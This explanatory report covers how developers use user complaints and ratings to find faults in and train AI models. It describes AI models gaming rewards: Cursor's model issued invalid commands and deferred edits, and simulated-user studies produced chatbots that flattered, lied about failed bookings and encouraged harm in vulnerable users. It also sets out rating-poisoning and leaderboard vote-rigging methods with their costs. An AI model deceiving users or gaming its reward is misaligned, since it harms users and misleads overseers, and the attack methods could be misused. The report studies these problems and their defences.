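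Comparing each server's share of complaints with its share of requests might have exposed the misrouting earlier. If, for example, the wrong servers handled 0.8% of requests and their users complained three times as often as everyone else, total complaints would rise by only 1.6%, which nobody would notice. But if each complaint included the server, those servers would account for about 24 of every 1,000 complaints instead of the expected eight. Chance would produce an excess that large less than once in 100,000 times. Software could add the server to each complaint automatically, so users would not need to know it.

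Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also concluded that it needed a continuous signal from users in addition to tests and monitoring.

### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated user complaints that Codex, its programming tool, was getting worse. Neither the company's own use nor its main product measures showed a decline. The team rebuilt the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact machine that had handled it (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team also publicised the command to get enough reports to spot an unusual number from any one cluster of machines. Staff were soon sorting more than 100 issues a day.

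OpenAI found no single large cause for the complaints that Codex had got worse. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. A subtle bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Answers also got worse when a long session forced the model to summarise its own work several times, and such sessions had become more common. A count of "Codex is worse" complaints would have mixed all these problems together.

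Some users complained correctly that tasks took much longer, but they were wrong about the cause. The company's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few reported sessions, engineers found the model retrying tasks and allowing more time on each attempt. A developer that checked only its response times would have dismissed these complaints.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic again had trouble with vague complaints, this time over the three changes to Claude Code. The bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning produced two seemingly unrelated kinds of complaint. It made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept ready. Software that grouped reports by meaning would probably have separated the complaints about forgetfulness from those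 about usage limits. The dates could have connected them, since both kinds would have increased after the release of 26 March.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The earlier change to the default amount of reasoning took longer to undo, even though the cause was known. Soon after that change on 4 March, users said the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company restored the old one on 7 April, 34 days after the change.

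By then, several customers had cancelled their subscriptions, others felt the company had "gaslit" them, and cybersecurity professionals had warned of dangerously poor code (Fortune, 2026). LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) counts seven weeks between the first change and the explanation, and argues that users blamed themselves in the meantime. People who blame themselves are unlikely to report a fault, so a company's silence can delay an incident alert. An early announcement would bring in more reports, including some about old or imagined problems. The developer should record the announcement date beside its report counts so that analysts do not mistake the increase for a worsening fault.

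## How training on user ratings goes wrong

Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI repaired their coding tools after reading what users had written. Developers can also train a model directly on user ratings without anyone reading them. A slight tendency among users to rate pleasant answers highly then affects what the model tells everyone.

### From a heart to a reward

A preference model, which scores answers during training, can learn from users' ratings instead of reviewers' choices. At Meta, Han and colleagues built a predictor of this kind from the hearts that people add to its chatbot's answers. They used a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest request, the answer, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart or 0 if not. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this penalty:

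penalty = −[*s* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the label and *p* is the predicted chance of a heart. A prediction of 90% costs 0.11 if the user left a heart and 2.30 if not.

Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so a predictor that always predicted no heart would be right about 99.9% of the time. The team therefore raised the share of training examples with a heart to 10%. However, an excellent answer that nobody marked still gets the same label, 0, as a terrible one.

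The developer then adds the predicted approval to its other reward signals. In the simplest version, it comes on top of a main score for quality:

total reward = main score + weight × predicted approval

Suppose a user asks what the chatbot thinks of a plan to sell the family home and open a restaurant. An accurate answer points out a serious flaw in the plan and gets 0.80 on the main score and 0.50 for predicted approval. A flattering answer praises the plan and gets 0.65 on the main score and 0.80 for predicted approval.

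| Weight on approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.21 |

The flattering answer scores 0.15 lower on the main score and 0.30 higher on approval, so it wins once the weight on approval exceeds 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5. This threshold depends on the pair of answers. A subtler flattering answer that scored only 0.03 lower on the main score, with the same lead on approval, would win at any weight above 0.1. A low weight therefore prevents crude flattery more reliably than subtle flattery.

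The flattering answer can also come out ahead without any change to the approval weight. At a weight of 0.4, the accurate answer in the example scores 1.00 and the flattering one 0.97. If the developer then cuts the main score's weight to 70% of its old value to make room for other signals, the accurate answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.775.

Repeated selection makes a small advantage grow. In Meta's training, the model wrote four answers to each request and learned from the one with the highest reward. If 10% of a chatbot's answers flatter and the reward always ranks those first, the selected answer will flatter 34% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the four does. If the chatbot copied the selected answers exactly, 34% of all its answers would flatter in the next round, and so would 81% of the selected ones. One round later, over 99% of the selected answers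 would flatter.

Real training moves in smaller steps, and usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard form:

reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for it. The penalty helps because a predictor is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Reward hacking gets worse as the model's answers move away from those, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

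The main score may also reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained on human preferences often chose well-written flattery over accurate answers. Paid reviewers still have one advantage over users as a source of ratings. The chatbot usually has no information about them, so it can't tailor its answers to their individual weaknesses.

### The case for using ratings

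User ratings cost almost nothing to collect, whereas developers pay reviewers for every judgement. The ratings also come from people with real tasks. Han and colleagues argue that expert reviewers who follow written guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities.

Another advantage is that ratings are current. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained one model to predict which of two answers paid reviewers would find more engaging. It was right 72.5% of the time on the newest batch of judgements in its training data, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would have scored 50%. The team also trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on requests from recent conversations and one on requests from conversations with earlier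 versions. The copy trained on recent requests got 10.6% more activity from its users.

Feedback from real conversations can improve a model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports that models trained on users' follow-up messages outperformed strong alternatives. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so discarding that information is hard to justify.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

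GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used the service each week. An update that April combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and more recent data. The update also added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

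The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company then tried it with a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. OpenAI uses such tests to look at thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But a model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so this result was weak evidence that training on the ratings had improved it.

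No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the process.

Accounts differ on how clearly staff warned of the problem. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the New York Times investigation and describes the tone team's objection as a warning against the release. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In both accounts, OpenAI put the users'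 response ahead of its testers' doubts, and it has since called the release the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and, late that night, changes its standing instructions to reduce the harm |
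| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one |

Some users reported that, besides giving absurd praise, the model supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

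OpenAI's two explanations describe the cause slightly differently. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second gives an "early assessment" that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

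OpenAI has established that the update included the thumbs signal and that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic. How much the signal contributed is less clear, because restoring the old version removed all the changes at once. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model with only that signal removed, but neither explanation reports such an experiment. The first explanation also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so their use alone may not have been enough to cause the problem. The early assessment is consistent with how combined rewards add up, since flattering answers get the highest total reward more often when the main signal is weaker.

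### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's explanations lack. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with the other weights fixed at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million requests.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
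|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so even the largest gain raised them only from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million answers. The true size of the 9.7% gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both heart-trained versions. According to the paper's summary, training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the 16% drop in helpfulness appears to contradict this.

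The team had good reasons to choose hearts. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of answers had 8% higher odds of still being active the following week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These links may not be causal, since people who already enjoy the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back. The predictor also worked well, as its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Training on it produced more hearts, so the problem was treating hearts as a measure of quality.

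People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Models trained on these hearts learned the pattern, and the version that gave hearts the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version, but in one of their examples, the version with a weight of 0.1 answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

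If the extra goodbyes drew hearts at the same rate as the old ones, they would account for only about two percentage points of the 28-point gain. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Filtering out the word "bye" would have hidden the most obvious symptom but left most of the change in place.

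Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This could matter for safety. If a chatbot asks the man with epilepsy what dose he takes and whether his doctor knows he wants to stop, it might notice the danger before it writes a schedule.

### Two live systems in 2026

Nie and colleagues had 15 versions of Meta's characters to learn from, including eight after the public launch in July 2024. They found thumbs ratings unsuitable as a direct reward for four reasons:

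- Users skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score well by recognising the topic.
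- The predictor relies too much on how happy the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The team still uses the predictions in a limited way. Its training process generates several answers to a request, ranks them partly by predicted thumbs-ups, and keeps a good one for the model to imitate.

Its main reward came from paid reviewers' choices, and training could exploit that reward too. On conversations with real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations with internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. The twelfth version's replies had also become full of emojis. When it went live, activity among its users fell by 2.9%.

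This project aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after launch did so. But the results don't show whether the people who chatted more were better off.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model on live user reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. The company turns users' responses to the current model into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious declines and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error.

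Cursor's model exploited two loopholes in its reward during training. One arose because Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The other loophole was that the model received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if this had continued, but Cursor caught the trend through monitoring, and engineers changed the reward. Training on hearts had caused the opposite problem in Meta's chatbot, which learned to ask too few questions.

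Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users trying to get something done will object. This is plausible for code, which often fails soon after a bad edit, but less convincing for medical or personal advice, where a user may stay pleased with a bad answer for months.

Cursor had earlier used live responses to train Tab, which suggests code as people type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, according to ZenML. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%. The improvement was mostly that programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore.

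### Training on simulated users

Researchers had shown before the GPT-4o episode that training on ratings could produce something worse than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had AI models play the users and rate a chatbot's answers in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
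|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a temptation, such as drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
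| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all these conversations. They trained it with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, much like a thumbs rating. In each round, they collected conversations, labelled the highest-rated ones good and the lowest-rated ones bad, and trained the model on them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model.

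In a further experiment, only some users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the reward by 0.5 points with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average reward by 0.48. Encouraging only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.01. That gain is small, but the reward from other users doesn't fall, so training can keep reinforcing the behavior.

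Harm to 2% of users barely affects average test results. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original. The model's written reasoning was no safeguard either. In a related version trained with 10% vulnerable users, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

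Two attempts to prevent the harm partly backfired. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy-style conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second used another AI model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This was harder for the filter to detect.

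Simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for real people. Williams and colleagues call their advice scenario unrealistic because the simulated users always had a good experience with the harmful act, but they argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real people give similar ratings. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research that describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies for human users" in tests of AI agents. Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human judgements led models to mislead their evaluators. In the GPT-4o episode, a real product became more sycophantic after training that included ratings, but OpenAI did not report in its accounts that the model singled out vulnerable users.

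In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later found that the danger depends on the setting. They trained 11 models of different sizes on adapted versions of three of the four scenarios, with half of the users vulnerable. Larger models learned to exploit vulnerable users less than smaller ones did in the therapy scenario (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84), but more in the advice and political scenarios (0.81 and 0.72).

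To find out why, the researchers changed the advice scenario step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and greater harm. The pattern came close to the therapy scenario's only after they also said openly which users were vulnerable and removed differences in how vulnerable and other users wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, and to be better at exploiting a hint, such as a message that begs for approval.

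Safety training protected the larger models in the therapy scenario. Two mid-sized models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots. But most standard safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful, and neither did the models' answers before training. The users were again simulated, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial systems have.

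### Which safeguards have evidence

Giving user ratings a low weight in training limits the damage but does not prevent it. At a weight of 0.1, the share of Meta's replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. Han and colleagues recommend training versions with several weights and comparing them, but this helps only with side effects that somebody measures. A low weight also does little to protect a small group of vulnerable users if harmful answers to them don't reduce the reward elsewhere.

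They also suggest, but have not tested, a stricter rule that counts approval only when an answer is already helpful enough. In the restaurant example, if the minimum main score were 0.75, the flattering answer would get no approval points. It would stay at 0.65 and lose at any approval weight. The rule depends on flattering answers getting low main scores. If this one scored 0.76, its approval points would count again.

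Separate safety signals have a mixed record. Meta trained its chatbot with a safety reward and a dedicated set of dangerous requests, but the chatbot's safety score still fell when Meta added users' heart reactions as a training signal. Filtering out ratings that penalised proper refusals helped only marginally. The simulations suggest that such filters work best on blatant harm and can push a model towards forms of harm that they miss.

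Some real-world evidence supports stopping early. After the twelfth version failed, Nie and colleagues decided that the reward model should rate a new version above its predecessor no more than 65% of the time, and ideally 60%. They treated a higher figure, or a wide gap between the results for real users and internal testers, as a sign of trouble. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. However, the team also changed its training data and its instructions to reviewers, so the limit may not fully explain the rise. The right figure for another product could be quite different.

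A penalty for drift doesn't always prevent these problems either, since Meta's heart experiment had one. Cleaning up the reward also has limits. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying emojis from earlier messages in the conversations, so the team had to remove them there too.

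Delayed outcomes may be the most promising safeguard, if the developer chooses the right one. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but reported no results at the time. Return visits would be a poor choice, because the sycophantic version had done well on that measure. Cursor's check on whether an edit stays in the code is better, since programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work. For medical advice, the equivalent might be a doctor's later assessment, which is slow and expensive to get.

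*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared reactions with true outcomes over much longer periods. Small models worked through 30 simulated tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Some runs lasted a year. In one version, the judge was a separate model that read only the user's reaction, and it mistook polite thanks after a failure for approval. Three of the five models that learned from this judge collapsed after the first night's training.

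An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models using this judge stayed close to those trained on true outcomes. They then declined slowly because there were too few lessons, although the lessons were still accurate. A developer that tested such a system only in its first two weeks would have missed the decline.

Even if a judge reads users' reactions perfectly, training on them goes wrong when users can't tell what the model did. In Kongsilp's customer-service tasks, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's records, so they often thanked the model for work it had not done. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. The models were very small and the users were simulated, but real people face the same problem when a chatbot says it has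 cancelled a subscription or checked a drug interaction.

A developer also needs tests that do not reuse the training signal. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how a model's answers to vulnerable users differed from its answers to everyone else, which can reveal harm that an average would hide. A developer could do the same before a release by writing pairs of requests that differ only in how much the user wants to hear yes. For example, one user might ask whether to stop taking a seizure medicine, while another has already decided to stop and wants encouragement. Doctors could then check whether both users get the same warning.

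## How hostile ratings can steer a model

Some people might rate answers in order to change a chatbot for other users, unlike those who left hearts on Meta's chatbot. Williams and colleagues list this deliberate steering, or data poisoning, as a source of bad feedback separate from users' taste for flattery and their limited view of what the chatbot did. A hostile group can aim all its ratings at one subject, whereas a taste for flattery is spread over many unconnected people.

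A group that submits hostile ratings could try to get the model to repeat a claim, for instance by giving high ratings to answers that describe epilepsy medicines as useless. It could try to weaken a safeguard by marking down every refusal to help with something dangerous. It could also try to make the model promote or disparage a product, such as a rival company's model.

### A few hundred ratings in the laboratory

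In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how far one ordinary user could change a model. Their simulated attacker could choose what to ask and how to rate the replies, but could not write the replies or access the training system. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker.

Those ratings changed how the model answered ordinary questions. Before training, when given two statements about an invented animal, the model picked the one that treated the animal as real in 5% of cases. After training, it did so in 51% or 65% of cases, depending on the attacker's prompts. For a false story about the financial markets, the share rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general test of ability hardly changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the effect.

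Hostile ratings can influence a model's choice between two statements more easily than its free writing. When asked open questions about the animal or the markets, the model reverted to what it had learned before, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers.

To make the model write insecure code, the attacker rewarded programs that skipped a standard security check. After only 200 hostile ratings, the model left out the check in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. If they are right, hostile ratings may weaken a model's safeguards more easily than they change what it accepts as fact, because a model that refuses a dangerous request often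 knows the answer.

The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. When the researchers mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still picked the false market story 73% of the time, probably because the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects and didn't counteract the hostile ones. A developer therefore can't rely on many honest ratings to outweigh those from a small hostile group. Training on fewer ratings would help more. If the developer uses a random 1% of the ratings it receives, the group has to send about 10,000 for 100 to be included.

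These results come from small laboratory models, and Hillel and colleagues tested no defences. Like Williams and colleagues, they mostly used KTO. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, they report an effect of only 11% on the questions about the invented animal. Commercial developers combine ratings with other signals and may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine.

### Rigged votes on a leaderboard

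Votes can also influence which model people use. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. These votes produce rankings that affect publicity and funding. Some developers compare their own models in a similar way, so hostile votes could influence which version a company releases.

The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

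chance that A beats B = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two models. Equal scores give each a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model 73%. Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. A vote between B and C can therefore lift A in the ranking, by lowering the score of B.

The site hides the models' names so that visitors can't simply vote for a favourite. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that simple software could recognise a chosen model from its answers more than 95% of the time. They then added hostile votes to an offline copy of the site built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 hostile votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Because the site picks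 models more or less at random, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 questions to get that many chances to vote on the right model.

An attacker can avoid most of the wait for a favoured model to appear by voting on every pair. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that 20,000 such votes raised a model by about ten places on average. When the attacker voted only on pairs that included the favoured model, the gain was four places. In some cases a few hundred votes improved a model's rank.

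In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) worked with a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Fewer than 2,000 hostile votes could lift many models by two or three places, and 10,000 lifted one model by 20 places. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes already cast. The site's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same small gain there might take about 100,000 hostile votes. Unlike in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, honest votes offer some protection here, because they concern the same models as the hostile ones.

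A group can even rig the ranking with honest votes. It asks questions that its favourite model handles unusually well, then votes for whichever answer is better. In the simulation, extra questions in Hungarian took one model from 33rd place to 18th. Checking for dishonest votes would not detect this. The site could give each language or subject a fixed weight, but the group could then look for a narrower speciality that the site does not track. Thumbs ratings have the same weakness, since users decide what they ask a chatbot about.

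Min and colleagues tested the first three defences below, and Huang and colleagues assessed the other two:

| Defence | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who keep casting the same vote | Removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack | Attackers can vary their votes |
| Flag users whose votes look unusual | Caught the cruder attacks | Attackers who imitate ordinary voters mostly escape |
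| Discard votes that contradict past results | Cut the best attacks from 9 or 10 places to 6 or 7 | Also discards honest surprises |
| Publish slightly altered scores | Exposed attackers who copied the public ranking | Makes the ranking less accurate |
| Require a new question each time | Adds about $2.20 per question | May fail if a model's answers carry a hidden mark |

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack on a system without defences costs about $440. At $2.20 a question, the 206,000 questions in the earlier example would add roughly $450,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but perhaps not a company with a lot of revenue at stake.

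All three teams ran their attacks offline. As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking, and the site already had bot detection and limits on use.

### Campaigns by real users

The best-documented campaigns by chatbot users have relied on publicity. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind that spring's sycophancy episode, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said their feedback had shaped two later models. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when 0.1% of users were choosing it each day.

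Fairly few accounts produced the public protest. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from nine days in August 2025. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counted 61,846 posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts over eight months. Neither count measures how many users agreed. Even 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 would be 500,000 people, about 80 times the number of accounts Wu found.

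The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that others could run it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

Protesters also use ratings and votes. In February 2026, users began boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app data, found that one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on Saturday 28 February and doubled again on Sunday. A developer that took those reviews as a measure of the quality of the chatbot's answers would have looked for a fault that probably didn't exist.

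Mass voting can also work against the people who do it. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's supporters dominated an OpenAI question session on Reddit, and that the company said heavy downvoting may have hidden some of its replies.

### When an organised complaint is right

Aims and methods help a developer tell a grievance from manipulation, but coordination doesn't, because both involve it. People with a grievance usually say openly what they want and ask the company to decide, while people who poison ratings try to change the model without anyone at the company making a decision.

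A campaign of hostile ratings can reflect both protest and a real difference between models. Suppose supporters of an old model give a thumbs-down to everything its successor writes. The developer could show some of them answers from both models without saying which model wrote which. If they rate the new model's answers much lower only when they know which model wrote them, the ratings reflect the protest and shouldn't be used for training. If they still prefer the old model's answers without knowing the source, they have noticed a real difference.

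A campaign can be right about one factual claim and wrong about another, so each claim needs its own check. About 8% of the posts that Wu could interpret concerned OpenAI's interventions in the model's behavior, including switching users to other models. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Supporters of GPT-4o also described its successors as cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claims behind the campaign and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

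Even a correct complaint doesn't settle what the company should do. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. Losing those can cause real distress, but OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as improved because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. The size of a protest doesn't help the company weigh that distress against the aim of reducing unhealthy reliance.

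Some complaints deserve attention even if few people make them. OpenAI plans to retire two of ChatGPT's voice modes on 11 December 2026. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) objects that some customers depend on the older one for accessibility. OpenAI could ask disabled users to test whether the replacement works for them. It can act on a complaint like this through an ordinary product decision, without training a model on the campaigners' ratings.

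### Caps and a waiting period

A cap on ratings per account limits how much one person can influence a model. If 100 hostile ratings are enough to shift a model, a cap of five ratings per account on each subject forces an attacker to use at least 20 accounts. The cap works only if accounts are hard to obtain, and it doesn't stop 100 real people from sending one rating each.

Holding new ratings back for a week or two before training gives staff time to inspect them. Reading a random sample is a weak check. If 100 of 10,100 ratings are hostile, a sample of 200 will contain about two on average, and 14% of the time it will contain none. Grouping the ratings by subject would put the 100 hostile ones together.

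Staff could then train two trial copies of the model, one with the suspicious group of ratings and one without, and compare their answers on that subject. This works only if the hostile ratings share a recognisable subject and somebody knows which answers are true. It also delays the use of honest feedback about a new fault, so urgent safety reports should go straight to a reviewer.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

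Community Notes, the volunteer system on X, looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. It predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term measures how well the rater's outlook, *f*ᵤ, matches the note's slant, *f*ₙ. Software finds the values that best reproduce the actual ratings. The basic rule publishes a note only if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025).

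Take two notes, with μ at 0.2, equally generous raters, and outlooks of +1 on one side and −1 on the other:

| | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Rating from the + side | Rating from the − side | Average if 90% of raters are on the + side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| Broadly helpful note | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 |

A simple average can favour a partisan note if many of its supporters rate it. The Community Notes rule publishes only notes that raters on both sides approve of. A chatbot developer could apply the same rule to answers and train only on those that pass, provided that enough people rate the same answers.

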